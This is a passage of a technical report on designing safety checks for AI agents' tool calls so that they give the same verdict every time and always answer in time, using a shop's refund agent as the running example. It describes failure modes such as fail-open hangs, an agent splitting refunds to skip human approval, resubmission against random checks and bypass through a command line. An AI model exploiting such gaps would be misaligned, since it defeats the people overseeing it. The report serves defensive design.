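# Safety checks that answer the same way every time and always answer in time

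## What an enforcement function does and how it can fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out using tools, which might search a database, send an email or move money. The model proposes a tool call based on the task and the results so far, the software runs the call and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. A model can misread a request or follow instructions that a stranger planted in an email, so developers often put a piece of code between the proposal and the tool. That code, the enforcement function ("the check" for short), receives the proposed action and returns a verdict before the action runs.

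A check returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny, or ask a person. The enforcement point is the part of the system that holds the action until the verdict arrives and then applies the verdict. The check and the enforcement point can fail separately. The enforcement point can let an action through despite a "deny", or the check can fail to return and leave the enforcement point waiting. NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its access control vocabulary, where a "policy decision point" computes decisions and a "policy enforcement point" enforces them.

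Suppose that an online shop runs an agent that handles complaints and issues refunds. Before the payment tool runs, the check consults an outside company's fraud-scoring service, which returns a number between 0 and 1, higher for more suspicious customers. The shop denies a refund if the score is above 0.8 or the customer has already had three refunds that day. After ten in the evening a person must approve anything over $100. A first version in Python takes six lines:

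```python
def check(refund):
    score = requests.get(FRAUD_URL, params={"customer": refund.customer}).json()["score"]
    if score > 0.8 or refunds_today[refund.customer] >= 3:
        return "deny"
    late = datetime.now().hour >= 22
    return "ask" if late and refund.amount > 100 else "allow"
```

An engineer could read this function in a minute and approve it, even though it can give different verdicts on the same refund, wait forever, or stop without giving a verdict.

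### The reference monitor

The idea of holding every action until a small piece of code has approved it predates AI agents by half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set it out for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. In what Anderson called a reference monitor, a mechanism checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

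Anderson attached three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper proof, since a mechanism that users can alter protects nothing. The system must always invoke it, and any program that escapes it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. (Theorists later worked out which policies a monitor of this kind can enforce at all.)

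GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, did not meet these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, but the supervisor program, which handled users' input and output, mostly ran with that protection suspended. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the enforcement mechanism, Anderson judged it far too large to test completely, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

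Whether the refund agent's check meets these requirements depends on how the parts of the system are connected. If the agent also has a general command line, it may be able to reach the payment system without going through the check. If it can edit the file that holds the refund limits, it can change the policy. A check that calls an outside scoring service depends on code that the shop's engineers have never read, which makes the requirement that the check be small harder to meet. Anderson's list does not separately cover a mechanism that starts work and does not finish, and the model assumes that the hardware works properly or is fault-tolerant.

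In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computers. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* reprints them and disputes how designers have interpreted one of them. Complete mediation, one of the two most relevant here, means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires designers to be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering an earlier answer, because the user's authority may have changed.

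The principle of fail-safe defaults is to start from no access and list the conditions that grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that an error in a list of permissions tends to refuse somebody who should get through, which people notice quickly, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The six-line check violates this principle because it lists reasons to refuse or to ask and allows everything else, including a refund to a card that the customer never paid with.

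### Four refunds that go wrong

Take a refund of $140 for a customer with a clean record. At 21:59 the check returns "allow", and a minute later it returns "ask". Or the fraud company retrains its model over lunch and the customer's score moves from 0.79 to 0.81, so that the check allows a refund in the morning and denies an identical one in the afternoon. Both verdicts follow the rules. But nobody who has only the refund and the code in front of them can predict the verdict, or explain it a month later. A deterministic check is one whose verdict depends only on its recorded inputs:

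verdict = f(action, policy version, facts supplied)

The same inputs then always give the same verdict.

A hang is different because no verdict comes. If the scoring service accepts the connection and then sends nothing, Requests, the Python library in the example, waits indefinitely unless the programmer has set a timeout. The second line never finishes, the enforcement point keeps holding the refund, and the agent stops in the middle of its conversation with the customer. The error log may show nothing, because the program hasn't raised an error.

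Engineers use two time limits to control how long a check can take. A timeout is how long the check waits for one external call, such as a request to a database, web service or language model, before abandoning it. A deadline is the time by which the whole check, including retries, must return a verdict. A check can stay within every timeout and still miss its deadline. For example, three attempts of two seconds each take six seconds, which is too long if the check must return a verdict within four. If the check cannot reach a verdict by the deadline, the enforcement point must apply the default decision, a verdict that engineers choose in advance.

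A crash also leaves the enforcement point without a verdict, but it does so quickly. For example, the service sends an error page where the code expects a number, Python raises an exception, and the check stops. The system has failed open if the refund then goes ahead, and failed closed if it blocks the refund. Vendors of agent products have to choose between these behaviors for their customers, and programmers can make the choice without noticing.

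*A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug*, a developer's account of a fault on their own machine, describes such a case. The developer had installed a hook, a program that runs automatically at a fixed point, to scan each change to a code repository for passwords and confidential text before it went in. The hook got its list of search patterns from a helper program. When the helper broke, the hook received an empty list and let a change through without searching for anything. A warning appeared on the screen, but nobody read it. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how often such failures happen, although the developer reports finding the same flaw in nearly every hand-written wrapper they had inspected.

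A deterministic check can run exactly as its programmer intended and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a rule limits each customer account to three refunds a day, and a fraudster opens ten accounts and collects thirty refunds in a day. The check returns "allow" on time for all thirty, and would do so again on the same inputs. Determinism even helps the attacker a little, because someone who learns that the nighttime limit is $100 will request no more than that. It also helps the engineers, who can reproduce the mistake, change the rule to count refunds by payment card, and run the new rule on the same thirty refunds.

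### Hidden inputs

Code varies between runs when it reads things that are not among its arguments. The six-line check takes one argument, the refund, and reads three other things: the reply from the scoring service, the shared table of today's refunds, and the clock. The common hidden inputs are these:

- The clock, together with the time zone of the machine. Two servers in different zones disagree about when ten in the evening begins.
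- Random numbers. A programmer might send one refund in fifty to a person at random, and a language model that picks its words by sampling also draws random numbers.
- Network replies, which change when the other company updates its data or its software.
- Mutable shared state, meaning stored values that other parts of the program can alter. If two refunds for one customer arrive together, both runs of the check may read a count of two, and both pass.
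- Iteration order. Python can put a set of text strings in a different order each time a program starts, so a check that applies the first matching rule from such a set may apply a different rule after a restart.
- Installed versions of the language, the libraries and the policy file.

Programmers easily overlook the last of these. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* reports that the machine with the broken hook had three Python interpreters, and the helper worked or failed depending on which one the system found first. The everyday interpreter had the component the helper needed, so the hook worked in ordinary sessions and nothing seemed wrong. The author rebuilt the helper to use only Python's standard library, ran it under all three interpreters, and confirmed that the fingerprints (hashes) of the output matched.

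The general fix is to record hidden inputs by splitting the check into two steps. The first step gathers the facts (score 0.42, one refund today, 21:59) and writes them down. The second computes the verdict from that record alone. The first step can still hang or crash, so it needs timeouts, but the second is deterministic even though the fraud service is not.

*Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft language for writing access policies from the standards body OASIS, requires an evaluation to use the date and time in the request if the request includes them. Otherwise, the software around the decision point supplies them. The draft also requires the decision point to behave as if every fact stays fixed from the moment a policy first tests it, so a policy that checks the fraud score twice in one evaluation gets the same score both times.

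### What determinism buys

Passing the facts in as arguments helps testing most directly. A test supplies inputs and compares the verdict with the one the engineers expect. If the test expects "allow" for the $140 refund and the check reads the real clock, the test passes all day and fails at half past ten at night. With the facts as arguments, the rules depend on four yes-or-no conditions: score above 0.8, three refunds already, ten o'clock or later, and more than $100. Sixteen test cases cover every combination. This is close to what Anderson meant by a mechanism small enough to test completely, though the tests cover only the step that computes the verdict and do not check whether the scores are any good.

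Determinism also lets engineers replay a check, which means running it again on recorded inputs to confirm that it gives the recorded verdict. Suppose the shop discovers in March that it paid a fraudster in January. The engineers run the check on the stored action, policy version and facts, and get "allow" again. They now know that the check applied the rules as written and that the error was in the low score. A "deny" would point to a hidden input or an unrecorded code change. Without the stored score, they would have to call the service again, and it would return March's score instead of January's.

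Resubmission matters more for agents than for most software because, when the check denies a call, the refusal goes back to the model as a result, and the model may propose the call again. Suppose a check varies at random, so that a refund it should deny has an independent 5% chance of passing on each attempt. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64% after twenty attempts and 92% after fifty. A deterministic check that refuses the first attempt will refuse every later one if its inputs are unchanged.

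A deterministic check guarantees the same answer only for unchanged inputs, and both the action and the facts can change. At night a refund of $300 needs a person's approval but three refunds of $100 do not, so an agent can avoid approval by splitting the sum. Only better rules prevent that. The facts can change if the system fetches a new fraud score at every attempt, and a customer near the threshold may then pass on the third try. The shop could keep the first score for an hour, but Saltzer and Schroeder warn about relying on remembered results. If thieves took over a customer's account ten minutes ago, the check would still use the old, reassuring score. How long to trust a score is a judgement about fraud that determinism does not settle.

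### When no rule matches, and when the check fails

A check can end without a clear "allow" or "deny" because the policy lacks a rule or because the check lacks a fact. For example, an agent might propose a gift voucher in place of a refund when the shop's policy has no rule about vouchers. The check itself is working in that case. If the agent instead proposes an ordinary refund while the scoring service is down, the policy covers the case but the check can't get the score. Retrying a minute later may fix the second problem but not the first.

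OASIS gives the two outcomes separate names in XACML 3.0, the access-control standard from which its 2026 draft descends. "NotApplicable" means that the decision point has no policy for the request. "Indeterminate" means that it could not evaluate the request, for reasons such as missing attributes, network errors while fetching policies, division by zero or syntax errors. In the 2026 draft, OASIS does not define how the basic enforcement point behaves in either case, so whoever builds one has to choose a default decision for both.

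Policy writers have to take care to keep the outcomes distinct, even in a language that names them. When a fact is missing, the draft by default produces an empty collection of values, and the policy writer has to mark the fact as required to get "Indeterminate". Suppose a rule denies a refund when any fraud score exceeds 0.8. If the collection is empty, the rule does not apply, and the refund may well pass. The broken hook failed in the same way, because an empty list meant both "nothing to look for" and "could not look". Its author fixed it by making the working program emit an explicit success marker with its results and blocking the change whenever the marker is absent.

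Massacci argues that the usual reading of Saltzer and Schroeder, that denial is always a safe default, rests on an unstated assumption that the system's purpose is to use information. In such a system, a user who fails to get a new permission keeps what they had before, and no harm follows. The assumption fails for software that controls physical things. In Massacci's reading of the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, the pilots tried to take control from the anti-stall software, but it denied them control while faulty sensors caused it to put the plane into a dive. Massacci also describes heaters in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta that lost their internet connection during an attack on the network and rebooted repeatedly to try to reconnect, until the heating shut down. A US government catalogue of security measures directs organisations to select a failure mode, open or closed, but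 Massacci points out that it does not explain how to choose.

The objection is strongest for aircraft, but it also applies to the shop's refund agent. Blocking a refund delays the customer by a day, while the shop may never recover a wrongly paid one, so failing closed is reasonable for refunds. But if the same agent can also freeze an account that a thief has taken over, blocking the freeze because the scoring service is down lets the thief keep using the account. Each action therefore needs its own default. The default may also differ by cause. The shop might deny any action that no rule covers, but send a refund to a person when only the score is missing. Nobody may be available at three in the morning, so the request to that person needs a time limit and a default of its own.

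## What theory says a check can guarantee

The shop wants its refund system to guarantee that no refund goes out before someone has confirmed the customer's identity, and that every customer with a valid claim eventually gets the money. Computer scientists call the first guarantee a safety property and the second a liveness property. A check that can only block actions can guarantee only safety properties. If it must also answer on time while depending on an outside service, its verdicts will vary with the speed of the network.

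### Safety and liveness

An execution is the sequence of steps a system takes, which may be endless. A safety property forbids some bad event. If an execution violates the property, it does so within a finite number of steps, and every possible continuation from that point violates the property too. For example, if the shop has refunded a stranger, confirming their identity an hour later does not undo the violation.

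A liveness property requires a good event to happen eventually. No finite record can show that a system has violated it, because the event may still come. For example, a customer who has waited three weeks for a refund might get it tomorrow. Adding a time limit turns the requirement into a safety property, because "a refund within 14 days" fails at a definite moment. A monitor may still be unable to enforce the time limit.

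Anderson did not say which policies a reference monitor could enforce. Schneider (2000) addressed this question in *Enforceable Security Policies*. He considered mechanisms that follow a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break the policy, a class that includes reference monitors and firewalls. Such a mechanism has only the steps so far and the next one, so it must judge each execution alone. Whether an agent's replies leak a customer's fraud score, for instance, depends on what the agent would have written if the score had been different, and the monitor has no record of that. It must also stop a forbidden partial execution even if a later step would have corrected the violation, because the program might end before taking that step. Finally, it must reject a forbidden execution after finitely many steps. Schneider proved that every policy meeting these conditions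 is a safety property, so monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

One of his examples comes from online commerce. After a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing. Likewise, the refund check can stop a wrong refund but cannot make the agent issue a right one.

Schneider's monitor halts the program, while the refund check returns "deny" and lets the agent continue. This difference matters little, because he argued that monitors which may either halt a program or notify it enforce the same set of policies. His result also means that blocking more than necessary never breaks a safety property. A monitor for a stricter policy therefore also enforces the looser one, though it blocks some harmless executions. At the extreme, a check that denies every refund satisfies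 every safety property about refunds but would be useless to the shop.

### An automaton for the identity rule

Schneider describes enforceable policies with security automata, each of which has a set of states, a starting state, and a list of moves between states. The automaton receives each step the program is about to take as an input. If it has a move for that input in its current state, it makes the move and the step goes ahead. If it has no move, the monitor blocks the step. His smallest example, which forbids sending messages after reading a file, needs two states.

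The rule "no refund before identity is confirmed" also needs two states for each customer:

| Current state | Identity confirmed | Refund | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed (start) | move to Confirmed | no move: deny | stay |
| Confirmed | stay | stay: allow | stay |

Suppose the agent looks up an order and then proposes a refund. The lookup leaves the automaton in Unconfirmed, where a refund has no move, so the check denies it. The customer then types in a code from a text message, the identity system reports a match, and the automaton moves to Confirmed. When the agent proposes the refund again, the check allows it. For many customers at once, the program can store the set of confirmed customers:

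```python
confirmed = set()

def step(event, customer):
    if event == "identity_confirmed":
        confirmed.add(customer)
    if event == "refund" and customer not in confirmed:
        return "deny"
    return "allow"
```

The verdict on a refund now depends on earlier events as well as the refund itself, so replaying the check requires the contents of `confirmed` from when it first ran. Anderson's tamper-proof requirement also applies to this set, because an agent that could report "identity_confirmed" itself could bypass the rule.

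The table matches the English rule only if "refund" covers every way of sending money to a customer. Schneider makes this point about his own example, where a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. The shop's agent might be able to reverse a card charge, add store credit, or cancel an invoice after the goods have shipped. An automaton that checks only calls to the payment tool lets all of these through.

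Schneider also requires each test that decides a move to be a total computable function, meaning it returns true or false for every possible input. Looking up a name in a set qualifies, but checking whether a fraud score is 0.8 or less does not if the program has to request the score from another company, because the company may never reply.

### Whether the check will finish

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) defines a policy as enforceable only if some deterministic Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can decide whether each intercepted action complies, and halts every time the monitor consults it. No tool can correctly determine, for every program written in an ordinary programming language, whether it always halts. This limit is known as the halting problem and goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

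The proof is short. Suppose that somebody has written `halts(program, data)`, which always returns a correct true or false. Then anybody could write this:

```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
    return "allow"
```

When `contrary` runs on its own source code, either answer from `halts` is wrong. If `halts` returns true, `contrary` loops forever. If `halts` returns false, `contrary` returns "allow" and stops. Therefore, the function `halts` cannot exist.

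The proof rules out only a tool that is right about every program. An engineer can see at a glance that `step` finishes, and a tool that may answer "don't know" can approve many checks. But a company that lets its customers upload arbitrary checks cannot build a filter that rejects every check that would hang and accepts all the others.

One solution is to restrict the language so that every program in it finishes, as some policy languages do. Restrictions can also make it possible to decide whether a policy is enforceable. Basin and colleagues showed that an algorithm can decide this when a finite-state automaton describes the policy, although the computation can grow steeply with the size of the automaton. They also proved that no algorithm can decide it for policies described by automata with an unlimited stack of memory.

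The other option is to accept any program and stop it when it has run for too long. A limit on computation steps stops the same program on the same inputs at the same point every time, whereas a limit in seconds can stop it at different points because a busy machine completes fewer steps per second. Both kinds of limit will sometimes stop a run that was about to finish. A step limit also fails to cover external calls, because a program executes no steps while it waits for a reply. The refund check therefore needs a time limit, which means its answer can vary between runs.

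### A slow service and a dead one

Suppose the check asks for a fraud score and has received nothing after two seconds. The service may have crashed, or its reply may be due in another tenth of a second. No program on the shop's side could tell which, because it has received nothing in either case. Waiting ten seconds leaves the same uncertainty. If the network guaranteed delivery within a fixed time and the service guaranteed processing within a fixed time, a silence longer than those limits allow would prove a failure. An asynchronous network has no upper limit on delivery time, and the public internet is close to that in practice.

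*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no protocol can guarantee that several processes will reach agreement on a single bit if even one of them may stop. The proof assumes that messages may take arbitrarily long, that processes have no synchronised clocks to use for timeouts, and that no process is notified when another stops. In outline, at least one starting state leaves both outcomes possible, and well-timed delays can keep both possible forever.

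The theorem does not apply directly to a check that requests one number from one service, because that check doesn't require several processes to agree. The theorem would become relevant if the shop ran several copies of the check that had to agree on how many refunds a customer had received. Fischer and colleagues wrote that such problems may still be solvable in practice, and called for models with more realistic assumptions about timing.

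Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, proposed treating a timeout as a suspicion. In their model, each process has a failure detector, which keeps a list of the other processes it suspects have crashed. The list can be wrong. In the implementation they sketch, every process regularly sends a message to show that it is alive. If a process doesn't receive this message in time, it adds the sender to its list. If the message then arrives, it removes the sender and allows it more time in future. They measure detectors by completeness, meaning that a detector eventually suspects crashed processes, and by accuracy, which limits false suspicions.

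Two processes can hold different lists at the same moment. If two of the shop's servers ask for the same customer's score at the same second, one could therefore receive 0.42 while the other gives up. Lengthening the timeout after each mistake reduces false alarms, but it also adds a hidden input, because the current timeout now depends on the server's history.

Chandra and Toueg found that some algorithms tolerate these mistakes well. If the detector behind a suitable agreement algorithm keeps making false accusations, the processes may never reach a decision, which is a loss of liveness, but they never reach conflicting decisions, so safety is preserved. A refund check has to get the same protection from its default decision, because a shop cannot withdraw a refund as easily as a detector can withdraw a suspicion.

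### Deny or allow when time runs out

The guarantee from denying a refund on timeout depends on how the shop words its rule. The shop wants to refuse refunds to customers whose score is above 0.8. If no score has arrived, the check cannot determine whether a refund would break that rule. It can enforce a stricter rule: pay a refund only if a score of 0.8 or less has arrived. Denying on timeout follows the stricter rule exactly, so it also satisfies the looser one. However, honest customers get no refunds while the service is down.

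If the check allows refunds on timeout, they continue during an outage, and some go to people the service would have flagged. Basin and colleagues call a monitor "sound" if it stops every violation and "transparent" if it never stops a compliant execution. Under the rule the shop cares about, a check that denies on timeout is sound but not transparent, while one that allows on timeout is transparent but not sound.

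*CAP Twelve Years Later* (Brewer, 2012) describes the same choice for databases whose copies lose contact. When a call times out, the program can cancel the operation, which reduces availability, or proceed and risk inconsistent data. Retrying only postpones the choice, and retrying forever amounts to choosing consistency. Brewer also notes that shorter time limits will force the choice more often when the network is slow but still connected.

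He describes handling operations with outside effects, such as charging a credit card, by recording the intention and carrying it out once communication is restored. The shop could do this with refunds by telling the customer the request is in progress. This keeps the safety property and also restores progress if the service eventually recovers. It suits refunds better than actions that are worthless an hour later, so the choice of default depends on how much harm a delay and a mistake would each do.

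### How a timeout makes verdicts vary

Whatever the default, a timeout makes the verdict depend on timing. Suppose that each call to the fraud service exceeds its timeout with probability q. Suppose also that the service would give the same answer every time, and that this answer leads to a different verdict from the default. Now run the check twice on the same refund. The runs disagree if the first times out and the second does not, which has probability q(1 − q), or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. In total:

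P(two runs disagree) = 2q(1 − q)

At q = 1%, this is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%. The rate over all refunds is lower, because some refunds would get the default verdict anyway. If the default is "deny" and the service's answers would lead to "allow" for 95% of refunds, the overall rate is about 1.88%.

An agent handling a long list of complaints may go through many checks. If each call independently has probability q of arriving late, the chance that at least one of n checks falls back on its default is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 50 checks and q = 1%, that is about 39.5%.

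| Chance q that a call times out | Two runs on one refund disagree | At least one default in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 92.3% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

At q = 100%, all runs agree because the check never uses the service's answer, so a shop could get the same agreement without calling the service. Without a timeout, every verdict would reflect the score, but some runs would never return one. Any timeout between these extremes limits the wait but makes the verdict vary from run to run. A longer timeout usually lowers q and makes customers wait longer.

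Both formulas assume that calls time out independently. Real failures often come in clusters, since an overloaded or broken service fails for everybody at once. If r is the probability that two calls both time out, the chance of disagreement is 2(q − r). If the calls are independent, r = q², which gives the formula above. If they always succeed or fail together, r = q and the chance of disagreement is zero.

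Suppose the service answers perfectly 99% of the time and is down for hours at a stretch during the remaining 1%. A call at a random moment still has a 1% chance of timing out. But a task that makes its 50 checks within five minutes has only about a 1% chance of having any time out, compared with 39.5% if timeouts were independent, and if one check times out, probably all 50 will. The expected number of defaults per task is half a check in both cases. Assuming independence therefore overestimates how many tasks are affected and underestimates how many checks default in each affected task.

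Clustered timeouts also mislead engineers who test a check by running it twice in a row. Both runs happen during an outage or both happen outside one, so they agree, while runs on two different days still disagree 1.98% of the time. Retries help little for the same reason. Two independent attempts would cut a 1% timeout rate to 0.01%, but a second attempt during an outage times out like the first.

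### Recording the timeout

The check can still be deterministic if the step that gathers facts also records timeouts, writing either "score 0.42" or "no reply before the timeout". Fischer and colleagues model processes this way. Each process follows fixed rules, while the message system may deliver a message or return a special marker for "nothing". Once the record contains what arrived, including the marker, the process's next step is fully determined.

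Replaying a recorded timeout gives the default verdict again, even after the service has recovered. The record has to contain the outcome the check acted on. Logging when the reply reached the server is not enough, because a reply can arrive in the same millisecond as the timeout and the program may have handled either one first.

Recording does not make two live runs agree. If the same refund comes in twice, one run may record a score and the other a timeout. Each run will replay perfectly, but the two verdicts can still differ, with the probability worked out above. A test suite that supplies recorded facts will pass every time, even if live runs disagree. To measure the disagreement, engineers have to run the whole check, including the external call.

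### Events that a monitor cannot stop

Schneider noticed that there are safety properties no monitor can enforce. An example is a limit, in seconds, on how long anyone may wait for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent the violation because it can't stop time. If the limit counts the program's execution steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit.

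Basin and colleagues turned this observation into a general theory by dividing events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. They compare two policies. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failed attempt, which a monitor can enforce by counting ticks and blocking logins until enough have passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request. If three ticks pass without a delivery, the monitor must accept this because the policy has not been broken yet, but it cannot then block the fourth tick, which breaks the policy.

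By their theorem, a monitor exists exactly when every violation happens at an event the monitor can prevent, an algorithm can decide which partial executions are acceptable, and a system that has done nothing yet complies. For the shop, "no refund within 24 hours of a change of address" meets these conditions, but "every refund request gets a verdict within four seconds" does not.

The distinction also explains why denial was the wrong default for the account freeze. Suppose the policy forbids purchases on an account after its owner reports a theft. The agent's check does not control the thief's purchases, so denying the freeze does not prevent a violation. Blocking an action is sure to preserve a safety property only when the check controls the events that would violate it.

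*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies this limit to safeguards on AI systems, which can suppress only events that the system controls and decide only on information they observe. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) builds the limit into a policy language for the Linux kernel. An automatic analysis sorts policies before they run, and a policy writer can attach a blocking action only to a policy whose violations the kernel can intercept.

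A monitor that can also cause actions can enforce some deadlines. In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024), the enforcer can suppress certain actions, cause others, and issue commands just before each tick of the clock. One of the paper's policies requires a company to delete a person's data within 30 days of a request. If the company has not done so as the deadline approaches, the enforcer orders the deletion itself. The paper's tool enforced a set of data protection policies in real time with modest overhead. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) describes a later tool that adds support for aggregations such as counts and sums, which a limit of three refunds a day would need.

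The same power makes the four-second rule enforceable. The enforcement point cannot stop the clock, but it can hold a timer and issue the default decision just before the deadline. Hublet and colleagues give a condition for this kind of guarantee. The interval t between ticks must be longer than all the delays combined:

t > δ(system) + 2δ(communication) + δ(enforcer)

Each δ is a worst-case time, and communication counts twice because messages travel both ways. If the system takes at most 100 milliseconds, each message 20 milliseconds and the enforcer 50 milliseconds, the total is 190 milliseconds, so a tick of 200 milliseconds is long enough. If the enforcer waits for the fraud service without a time limit, δ(enforcer) has no upper bound and no tick is long enough. The part that holds the timer must therefore be able to act while the external call is still pending.

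## Policy languages built to terminate and repeat

One way around the halting problem is to write the rules in a language too limited to express an endless program. A refund check written in Python can loop forever or open a network connection. A policy language allows neither, so engineers can know without reading a rule that it will finish and give the same verdict on the same facts.

### The refund rule in Cedar

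Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe its design. Each policy has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that names who may do what to which resource, and optional conditions. Conditions can compare values, test membership of a group and do simple arithmetic. The language has no general loops, no input or output, and no stored values that a policy can change. The application has to supply every fact that a rule uses. The shop's refund rule looks like this:

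```
permit (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when {
  context has score &&
  context.score.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("0.8")) &&
  context.refundsToday < 3
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when {
  context.hour >= 22 &&
  context.amount.greaterThan(decimal("100.0")) &&
  !context.approved
};
```

Cedar's authorizer, the program that evaluates policies, finds every policy whose scope and conditions match the request. It returns "Allow" if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does, and "Deny" otherwise. An agent that proposes a gift voucher therefore gets "Deny", because no permit policy covers vouchers. The order of the policies doesn't matter, because evaluating one policy cannot change anything that another reads, and a single matching forbid policy denies the request wherever it appears in the file.

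Cedar has no "ask a person" verdict, but the shop's code can produce one by evaluating the request twice. The code first evaluates the request with `approved` set to false, and if the result is "Allow", the refund can go ahead. If the result is "Deny", the code evaluates the same facts with `approved` set to true. If the second result is "Allow", only a person's approval is missing, so the verdict is "ask". If it is "Deny" again, approval would not help, so the verdict is "deny".

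The test `context has score` covers the case where the fraud service did not reply. Without a score, the permit does not apply and the shop refuses the refund. If the policy writer had instead permitted refunds in general and forbidden those with a score above 0.8, a missing score would cause an error in the forbid policy. Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error when making its decision, so it would allow the refund. Cedar reports the error alongside the decision, but an application that reads only the decision will miss it.

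Cedar also has a validator, which checks policies against a schema that lists the facts and their types. If the schema marks the score as optional, the validator rejects any policy that reads the score without first testing that it exists. This prevents the error caused by reading a missing score, but the policy can still be wrong. For example, a policy that forbids refunds when "a score exists and is above 0.8" passes the validator but doesn't block a refund with no score.

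### What the proofs cover

The Cedar team wrote a second, simpler version of the language in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof is valid. Cutler and colleagues used this version to prove that a request is always denied if a forbid policy fits it or if no permit policy does, and that every allowed request fits some permit policy. They also proved that the authorizer can safely skip policies that its index marks as irrelevant, and that a policy that passes the validator will not cause a type error on data that matches the schema.

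*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, lists proofs of the two properties that matter most for a repeatable check. The order of policies and any duplicates do not affect the decision, and Cedar's functions always terminate. Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates. While writing these proofs, the team discovered that their validator could run forever on certain inputs. Their random tests had missed this bug because they were extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggers it.

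All of these theorems are about the 1,673-line Lean model. Customers run a separate 15,693-line program in Rust, a mainstream language with more libraries and developers than Lean. To check that the two agree, the team runs both on millions of randomly generated policies and requests and compares the answers. The tests run daily, with six hours for each property. By the time of the paper, these tests and tests of the Rust code alone had found 21 bugs, while work on the proofs had found four. In one case, the Rust program accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the model did not. In another, the two programs measured the length of a string differently, and the team dropped the feature because it would confuse users.

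Random testing depends on the quality of its inputs. Disselkoen and colleagues found that in a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from one of their generators were just "true" or "false" and exercised little of the code. They added a generator that reduced the share to 9.7%. The tests still missed crashes on some malformed policies and an error in how the Rust program decided group membership. An organization that uses Cedar therefore has strong evidence that the check will finish and give the same answer each time, but it still needs a default decision for when the check crashes.

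### How fast Cedar is

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with two other open-source systems, OpenFGA and Rego, on three sample applications. For each size of application they generated 200 sets of data and sent 500 random requests to each. On median times averaged over all sizes, Cedar was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego. The times below, in microseconds, come from an application modelled on Google Drive:

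| System | Median, 5 of each item | Median, 50 of each item | 99th percentile, 50 of each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | under 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 | 1,933 |

"Items" here are users, groups, documents and folders. Cedar's developers made the comparison, and it favours Cedar in some respects. All three applications give permissions to groups within groups, which Cedar and OpenFGA handle directly but Rego must compute inside the policy. Rego scales much better if the application computes the memberships beforehand. The test used OpenFGA's in-memory storage, which OpenFGA's developers told the Cedar team they intend mainly for debugging.

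The measurements also leave out the time spent fetching data. If the fraud service takes 200 milliseconds to reply, the shop waits 40,000 times longer for the score than for Cedar's five-microsecond decision, and a faster policy engine would not noticeably shorten the check. How evaluation time can grow matters more for the deadline. Cutler and colleagues say Cedar's running time is roughly proportional to the size of the input, or to its square in the worst case. They say Rego's is exponential in the worst case, although they expect typical policies to stay well below that.

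AWS has since built Cedar into a product for agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each tool call and evaluates it against the customer's policies before allowing or denying it. In this report's terms, the gateway is an enforcement point and the policy engine behind it is the check. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway also finds the tools the policies would always deny and removes them from the list the agent sees.

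AWS states that identical requests always get the same decision, whatever the state of the system. This holds only if the current time counts as part of the request. One of AWS's own examples forbids a refund more than 90 days after the order by comparing the order date with the current time, so the same refund can pass one day and fail the next.

### A network call inside a policy

Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project (OPA), is declarative: a policy describes the conditions for an answer, and the engine works out how to test them. This makes a Rego policy look as self-contained as a Cedar one. But Rego has a built-in function, `http.send`, that makes a network request in the middle of an evaluation, so the shop could write its fraud rule like this:

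```rego
default allow := false

score := http.send({
  "method": "GET",
  "url": sprintf("https://fraud.example/score/%s", [input.customer]),
  "timeout": "2s"
}).body.score

high_risk if score > 0.8

allow if not high_risk
```

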